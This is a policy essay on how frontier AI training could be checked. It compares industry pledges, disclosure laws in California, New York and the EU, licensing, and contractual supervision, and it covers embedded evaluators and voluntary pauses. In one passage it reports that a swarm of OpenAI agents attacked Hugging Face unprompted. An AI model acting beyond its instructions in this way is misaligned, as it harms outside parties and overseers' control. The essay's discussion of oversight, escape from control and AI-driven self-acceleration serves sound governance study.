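# Disclosure, Licensing and Public Oversight of Frontier AI as Alternatives to Industry-Led Coordination

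## What has to be checked in frontier AI training, and four ways of checking it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies train them, at great cost and mostly in private, and governments and companies disagree about who should check the training. Some would leave it to the companies, acting together. Others want a law requiring companies to disclose what they do, mandatory licences for training or releasing these models, or a public supervisor with standing access to the companies. As of 4 December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had legislation for frontier models, but the US Congress had passed none. The closest thing the United States had to a national arrangement was an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia had signed with President Trump in September. The accord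 is voluntary, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and lawmakers had not settled what a federal statute should contain.

### What happens in a frontier training run

A frontier AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training sets them. In the longest stage, the developer's computers feed the model text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model further through fine-tuning, which uses selected examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to a high score.

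Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on the computer's version of decimal numbers. According to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many. Several laws now set their threshold at 10^26. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to reach it, and 32,000 such chips would need about three months.

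Lawmakers chose this number because they had no better one. Belfield argued that tying scrutiny to dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. A company can estimate compute before training starts. A recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, therefore calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The approximation holds only as long as more compute keeps producing more capable models, and Belfield made his whole case conditional on that.

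Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, disputes the condition. Developers can now get more capability from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or embedding it in software that gives it tools and memory. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more work when it is used. Even so, Ansari keeps the thresholds as a pre-screen. That seems the right use for them, because an authority can use a compute figure to decide which companies to look at but can learn very little from it about how dangerous a given model is.

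The infrastructure for frontier AI training is hard to hide because the data centres are huge and the advanced chips come from very few suppliers. But the same chips can train a model or serve it to customers, so activity at a data centre does not show which is happening, let alone what data was used or what the tests showed. That information is in the developer's own logs. Belfield noted that, until shortly before he wrote, governments learned of new frontier models when a company announced them or chose to give notice.

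### Five claims that someone may want verified

The most basic claim to check is how much compute went into a model, because this determines whether a law applies at all. California's statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that builds on an earlier model must therefore include that model's compute in its total, and an outsider who missed a stage would underestimate the total.

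The kind of training a company did also has to be checked, because two runs of equal size can produce very different models if one includes thousands of hacking exercises. Existing law is least useful for checking this claim. A developer releasing a model in California must state such things as the supported languages and intended uses, but it does not have to give a compute figure or describe the training.

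When developers report on safety tests, they make claims about what the tests found and which safeguards they adopted in response. A developer may truthfully report that a model stayed below its danger threshold even though the testers made little effort to elicit the dangerous capability. It may also have tested a different version from the one it released. Someone checking the claims therefore needs to know how the tests were done, which version was tested and what the developer decided afterward, as well as the result.

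Internal deployment, a company's use of its own model, is harder to observe because no customer sees it. California, New York and Illinois all define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish a release report for a model they use only internally. Large developers instead send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. This gap in public reporting matters more as companies give more of their own work to AI. Advocates of regulation told AP that AI systems are doing more of the work on new models autonomously, and with less transparency about their reasoning.

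The remaining claim is about incidents, and its meaning depends heavily on how the law defines them. Under the three state laws, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could truthfully report no critical safety incidents in a year when thieves copied its best model, provided nobody had yet been hurt. Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the injury condition for both.

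The evidence available for checking these claims varies. Compute use requires chips, electricity and time, all of which someone outside the company supplies or can measure. An incident may become known through its victims. For training methods, test results and internal use, the only evidence is often what the developer recorded and is willing or obliged to hand over.

### Four routes

Three questions separate the possible arrangements: who receives the information, who can check it, and who can stop the activity.

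Under industry-led coordination, the companies agree on how much information to release and whether it goes to the public, rival companies or invited evaluators. They also decide who can check it, and only the developer can halt its own work. The September accord takes this approach, with internal and external auditors and what Trump has called "self-policing". The companies understand the technology best and need not wait for a legislature, but Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP that technology executives cannot reliably police themselves.

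Mandatory disclosure legally requires companies to report information. The public receives some of it and a government agency receives more, and an authority can punish a company that fails to report or makes a false statement. Companies still don't need permission to proceed. The law may require much the same documents as companies provided before. A release from the California State Senate presents SB 53 as codifying voluntary commitments that the companies had already made, to level the playing field. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with structured transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation, without freezing the technology.

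Under licensing, a developer sends its evidence to a public authority and may not begin the activity until the authority is satisfied, so doubt or delay by the authority is enough to stop it. Belfield sketched how a government might introduce licensing in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually need approval. A government could require similar approval before a model is released.

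Illinois comes close to requiring a licence. From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. A developer can meet these conditions by filing and paying, whereas a licence would require someone to judge the model or the developer's precautions.

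Unlike a licensing authority, a public supervisor oversees companies continuously. It can demand information whenever it sees a reason to, without waiting for an application or a scheduled report, and it can examine a company's work for itself and require changes. It can also halt a model if the legislature gives it that power. Being housed in a regulator does not make an office a supervisor. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) places the state's new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, New York's financial regulator, but an office that only received the reports that developers must file would still be part of a disclosure regime.

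Any of the four routes can use independent audits and compute measurement. The September accord provides for auditors without legal compulsion. Illinois adds an annual audit to a disclosure law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to meet opponents' concerns removed a similar audit duty in California that would have begun in 2030. Belfield wanted audits of data centres and reports on chip use to back up government control of training runs. The consequences of an audit differ by route. Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides what to do about an auditor's adverse finding, while under a licence the finding could keep the model from being trained.

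### Which developers the rules reach

All these laws use training compute to determine which models they cover, and the American ones add a test of company size.

| Rule | Status on 4 December 2026 | Training compute | Size test for the fuller duties | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | Above 10^25 | None in this article | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | AGORA |
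| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | New York State Senate |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Illinois General Assembly |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, text of 22 July 2026) | Not passed | Above 10^26 | Large: over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | U.S. House of Representatives |

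President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had earlier set 10^26 as the threshold at which developers had to report to the federal government. Ansari lists the order as revoked.

The European and American figures differ by a factor of ten and are used differently. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. In the American texts the number is part of the definition, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside them, however capable it is.

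The size tests have changed. New York first defined large developers by their spending on compute, more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million in total, before it adopted California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California had already raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Accountants already check revenue, but it is a poor guide to what a laboratory can do, since a well-funded company can train a very large model before it sells much. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover some of these companies. A developer with no revenue, and no affiliate with revenue, would be exempt from the fuller duties under every American text in the table, though the state laws would still require it to publish a basic report at release and to report critical safety incidents.

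A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although Article 51 empowers it to do so. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates every year, starting by January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. This would relieve companies whose models had become ordinary, but it would not address the problem Ansari raises of a dangerous model that never reaches the threshold.

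### The developer knows more, and has a stake in the answer

Whichever route a government takes, it starts from a weak position because the developer counts the operations, designs the tests, sets the thresholds for judging the results, and makes the first decision about what to redact before publication. The developer also gains from a favourable result, which may mean an earlier release, fewer legal duties or calmer investors. California's legislators recognised this problem, at least for coverage, when they told the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". They also found, as New York's did in almost the same words, that not all developers were voluntarily reporting consistently and sufficiently. These are legislative findings, not measurements, but both states otherwise credit the major companies with making safety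 frameworks an industry practice.

Companies do report some bad news. The California working group quoted in the State Senate's release drew on the companies' own publications for its evidence of "concerning capability jumps", and several chief executives have warned in public that their technology could end in catastrophe. But a general warning does a company less harm than admitting that a particular model failed a particular test shortly before launch, and outsiders cannot always tell a complete account from a selective one.

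The law can only partly close the gap. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but an authority will usually need internal company documents to prove a violation. Some secrecy is legitimate because full publication could expose trade secrets or help thieves reach the model weights, and the statutes allow redactions on those grounds. One odd result is that in Illinois the auditor, whom the developer selects and may pay, is entitled to see the unredacted material, while the state agency is entitled to a redacted audit report.

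The developer may also not know the answer, and a duty of candour would not fix that. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that, with frontier models, "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." A company can therefore report honestly and still be wrong, and even an inspector who reads every file will repeat the mistake. To catch it, outsiders have to run their own tests, and Belfield pointed out that this requires access to the model and perhaps to its weights.

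## Coordination among the companies themselves

Under industry-led coordination, each company decides whether outsiders get the access they need to test its models. By December 2026, several frontier developers had made joint safety pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI had also separately admitted outside evaluators and slowed or postponed some of their training. The joint limits on progress that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September had not been adopted.

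### From a company's policy to a joint pledge

Coordination usually starts with a safety framework that a developer writes for itself. The developer picks a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, describes how it will test for that capability, and commits to particular safeguards, or to a halt, if a model crosses a stated threshold. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, called these promises if-then commitments and compared them to a minimum viable product, the rough first version of software that a company releases early to find its faults. He accepted that they would often be vague and thinly justified, but wanted them anyway because research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risk, and regulation written too early might be wrong.

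In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and the commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

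Outside evaluators come in by consent. The company picks them and settles by contract what they may see and publish.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to.

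Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that the third step was for democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments, possibly over a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. Anthropic committed itself to just the first step, the only one that did not require agreement from others.

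Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to match that commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Google DeepMind supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also called for slower development. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, linked to the letter when describing the growing number of researchers and industry leaders who thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to slow down soon. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,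 Cotra (2026) warned that it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies were not yet making structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) noted that the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported in September that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The lawyer Jonathan Tam sees the accord and a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations as part of the administration's preference for voluntary safeguards. Huang and Trump could back the accord while rejecting Amodei's essay because a promise to admit auditors does not commit a company to slow down.

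### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic acted on the evaluator pledge within five weeks, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described METR's terms at Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Of the terms that the commentator thezvi set out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's are the most detailed.

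| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Period | Continuing | Four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have them | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, researchers |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI provides what each stage of the assessment needs |
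| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reporting what staff say | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Described by | CNA, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) | thezvi |

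thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that a four-month assessment with selected access falls short of what Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, which asked for less. Anthropic's arrangement has gaps as well. It withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, although it says it tries to share such details after internal approval when they matter, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Its other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

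Shortly before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. Staffing is also a constraint. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with a frontier laboratory's internal documents.

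In a separate review, from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders could not have learned this from the released models alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could give others a roadmap for going faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic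 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason to withhold the details, but withholding them leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

There is less to report on joint limits. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic had been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). A common scale helps companies compare problems, and none of them has to give up its lead to adopt one.

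### The case for leaving it to the companies

Speed is the best argument for this route. METR had access to Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's essay, while Congress was still debating what a statute should contain. Companies can also revise a framework as soon as they find a fault in it, and they employ many of the people who understand the models best. Their commitments can also apply across borders, as the Seoul commitments did by covering companies in China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Europe, which no American statute could have bound on the same terms.

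Amodei (2026) believes that competition can help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits and customers reward a company for a responsible practice and its rivals then copy it. Altman's same-day promise fits this account, but OpenAI's narrower agreements in November suggest that a rival may copy the announcement more fully than the practice. Recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, so the mechanism should work better for published reports than for decisions made during a training run. Amodei does not claim that the mechanism is enough, and also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that thezvi singled out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

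### Why an agreed slowdown is hard to keep

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth $20 billion. If they develop at the same pace, each takes $10 billion. If one races while the other slows, the racer takes $16 billion and the other takes $4 billion. Each company also expects to lose $2 billion to accidents if both slow, $5 billion if one races, and $6 billion if both race. Subtracting those losses gives the following payoffs in billions of dollars, with A's first.

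| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 8, 8 | −1, 11 |
| A races | 11, −1 | 4, 4 |

If company B slows, company A earns 11 by racing and 8 by slowing. If B races, A earns 4 by racing and loses 1 by slowing. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice. They both race and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a mutual promise to slow down does not change the payoffs.

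Verification can deter cheating. Suppose the companies agree to slow down, and each will resume racing if an inspector catches the other cheating. Let *p* be the chance that the inspector catches the cheating early enough to wipe out the cheater's head start. A company that cheats earns 4 if it is caught in time and 11 if it isn't, which averages 11 − 7*p*. Keeping the agreement earns 8, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the inspector catches only one cheater in five in time, cheating earns 9.6 on average, and deterring it would take a penalty of more than 8 for each cheater caught.

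Even a perfect inspector cannot make the companies sign an agreement, because a company that expects its rival to race from the start still does best by racing. The result also depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If each expected to lose 4 more whenever anyone raced, racing against a slower rival would earn only 7, and both could keep a slowdown without any inspector. Part of the disagreement over pacing is therefore about the size of the risk rather than trust.

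Coordination gets harder with more companies, because those that sign an agreement also have to worry about those that don't. Amodei accepts that the perceived need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### Pauses and what outsiders could confirm

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The payoff table shows why a company might do this, since a company that pauses alone gets the worst outcome. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes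 a later pledge to slow down, made in June, that applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep.

Companies have nevertheless slowed down without a deal. OpenAI said in August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic reported the same month that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also moved several dozen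 staff into safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These measures are costly, and the simple model above does not predict them. Fear of an accident, a wish to head off regulation or a comfortable lead could each explain a short delay, though not necessarily a long one.

Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day pretraining began. The best corroboration was in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. Anthropic had already told investors there that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus does not show whether the company met its own conditions for resuming.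 Watching the data centres would not settle the question either, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects and could use the same chips to serve customers. METR's embedded team should be able to see whether a large run has begun, but it may not be able to publish the date, because Anthropic treats some compute and training information as commercially sensitive.

The effect of a pause also depends on whether it covers internal use. Anthropic has held back some general releases, but METR attributed much of the company's acceleration to unreleased models used internally. Three of these finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reported, and a pause in releases would not have affected them. Anthropic's new rule does delay some internal use. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research on making later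 models more capable. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Safety and security research is exempt from the voluntary wait, so the company decides which projects qualify for the exemption.

The company also makes the first judgement about whether it has passed its own thresholds. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Cotra could share her reading publicly, but nobody outside Anthropic could force the company to act on it.

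### Antitrust law

Amodei called coordination between companies "legally challenging" and said it would need an antitrust waiver from the US government, Infobae reported. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a deal among competitors to limit output, regardless of motive. An agreement to delay better AI models could look very much like such a deal.

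A safety motive may not protect an agreement among AI companies to delay new capabilities from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and said that an argument against competition itself should be made to Congress. An older case is closer to the AI companies' position. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. Unlike the carmakers, who were accused of holding back a safety improvement, AI companies would be holding back capabilities to improve safety. An outsider might still struggle to tell whether a joint delay served the public or protected the companies from competition.

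Antitrust law allows much of what the companies already do. A single company can postpone its own training run. Rivals can generally share safety research or develop technical standards if they do not use the work to disguise restrictions on competition, and they can lobby together for a law that slows everyone down. Legal risk arises when they agree with each other on dates, compute ceilings or release schedules.

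In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme that would cross that line. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after the danger had been analysed and adequate precautions were in place. In one version, a single auditor would test several companies' models, which would supply the verification missing from the payoff example. Alaga and Schuett named antitrust law as one of the main obstacles.

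Congress could exempt such an agreement by statute. Existing tools are weaker or untested for this purpose. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but the letter does not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, but nobody has established whether a slowdown in AI would qualify. A well-drafted exemption would need to be narrow. It might cover agreed safety conditions and exclude prices, customers and wages. It would also need a public official to approve the terms, so this version of industry coordination could not begin without the government.

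### Three precedents

The New York Clearing House, which banks founded in 1853 to settle payments among themselves, shows that competitors can police one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, before the United States had a central bank, the Clearing House responded to rumours about a member by examining the bank and publishing the results, and it suspended or expelled any bank that did not pass. Members had strong reason to be strict because they jointly backed emergency loan certificates in a panic, so one member's bad loans could cost the rest money. An expelled bank also lost direct access to the settlement system. But most trust companies, which competed with the banks, were outside the Clearing House, and the panic of 1907 hit them hardest. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later. AI companies do not guarantee each other's losses, and a company expelled from the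 Frontier Model Forum could still train and sell its models.

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and report confidentially to its management. The industry's insurer takes INPO's ratings into account. Operators accept the inspections partly because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, which is why Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

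Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes in management. The regulator's power to close the plant gave the company a stronger reason to act on INPO's criticism. Unlike AI companies, most utilities also sold electricity in protected territories, so a utility could help another run its reactor safely without helping a competitor.

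LIBOR shows what can happen when an industry relies on figures that nobody else can check. In a process run by the British Bankers' Association, a trade body, a panel of large banks estimated each day what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. LIBOR was the average of the middle half of these estimates, and it set payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Banks did not have to base their estimates on actual loans. Some adjusted them to benefit their traders' positions, and during the financial crisis some reported low rates to look healthier than they were. Barclays paid about $450 million to British and American authorities in 2012, and Britain then put the setting of LIBOR under public regulation.

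A company's estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research has the same weakness, because it rests on internal data and affects how investors and lawmakers see the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company exceeded that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The two versions are compatible, and the difference between them is not evidence of manipulation. But the public version would have given readers a firmer impression than the company's analysis supported, and only an evaluator with access to both versions could point this out.

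### Supervision by contract

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to give outsiders the power to stop a company without waiting for a statute. Laboratories would first publish who can halt training or deployment, who can override that person, and how long each new system takes to build compared with how long it takes to check. One company can do this alone without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. Companies would then sign a contract giving an independent supervisor the power to stop them, and a law would eventually make the arrangement durable.

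The supervisor would be a team inside the laboratory with an employee's access. All the participating companies would contribute to a fund that pays the team, so that no company could cut off funding for its own critics. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. It could stop three published kinds of activity: a new training run that exceeds a set amount of compute, the release of a model that passes a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive.

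This goes well beyond the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues respond that bank supervisors have independent funding and a known series of escalating measures that ends in the power to act. They say no laboratory has yet said who outside the company can stop anything.

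The contract's stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, much as a treaty enters into force after enough countries ratify it. This addresses the first-mover problem in the payoff example, because no company would have to slow down alone. It does not prevent a signatory from later withdrawing or moving the work to another jurisdiction, which the paper concedes is most likely when the stakes are highest. The paper calls for investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business, so that a company would have something to lose by leaving. Because the contract would be an agreement among competitors about when each may train or release a model, it would probably need the antitrust protection that Amodei has asked for.

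The design of the independent body is unfinished. In the paper's main text, only this body can extend an emergency stop, but the term sheet at the end describes a much weaker body of five to seven members who judge companies' published answers, do not inspect models and have no power to stop anything. Such a body could embarrass a company for failing to name a responsible person, but it would have little basis for deciding whether to keep a training run halted. The rules on funding and conflicts of interest are firmer. No contributor may provide more than 20% of the funding, so the body would need at least five contributors, and no laboratory under review could have a seat.

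The paper supports its case with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank stress tests, but its authors call these illustrations, not evidence that the arrangements would transfer to AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The authors regard the contract as a way to build expertise while legislators write the law, and they expect it to bind only willing companies.

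## Mandatory disclosure to the public and to government

A disclosure statute binds every company that meets its definition, not just those that sign a contract. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted one for frontier models. All three require companies to publish some documents, submit some confidential reports to a government office, and report particular incidents, but the required contents differ a good deal.

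California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, which copies most of California's text, on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In Europe, the AI Act states the duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

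### Published frameworks and model reports

In California and New York, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. Neither state sets the thresholds. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can lawfully lower its own standard as long as it explains why.

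The other public document is a report released with each new model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did under the framework. The statutes define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving help with a weapon of mass destruction, a largely unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from human control. Developers can leave out lesser risks. The statutes also don't specify how long a summary should be or how much effort testers must put in.

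Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Neither state government routinely receives the full text. The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the attorney general see unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version only allows the state's new AI office to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

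Europe puts disclosure to the regulator ahead of disclosure to the public. Signatories of the Code send full documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may cut sensitive commercial information from that summary. European citizens may therefore have a weaker claim to a published report than Californians, even though the European regulator knows far more than California's.

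### Confidential reports to government

Under the Code, a company must send the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally. The framework must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. The company must also submit a separate Model Report by the day a model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and describes how the model has been used to develop or evaluate other models. It must also mention technical changes that affect the wider risk, such as a method that makes it easier to spread training across several sites, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

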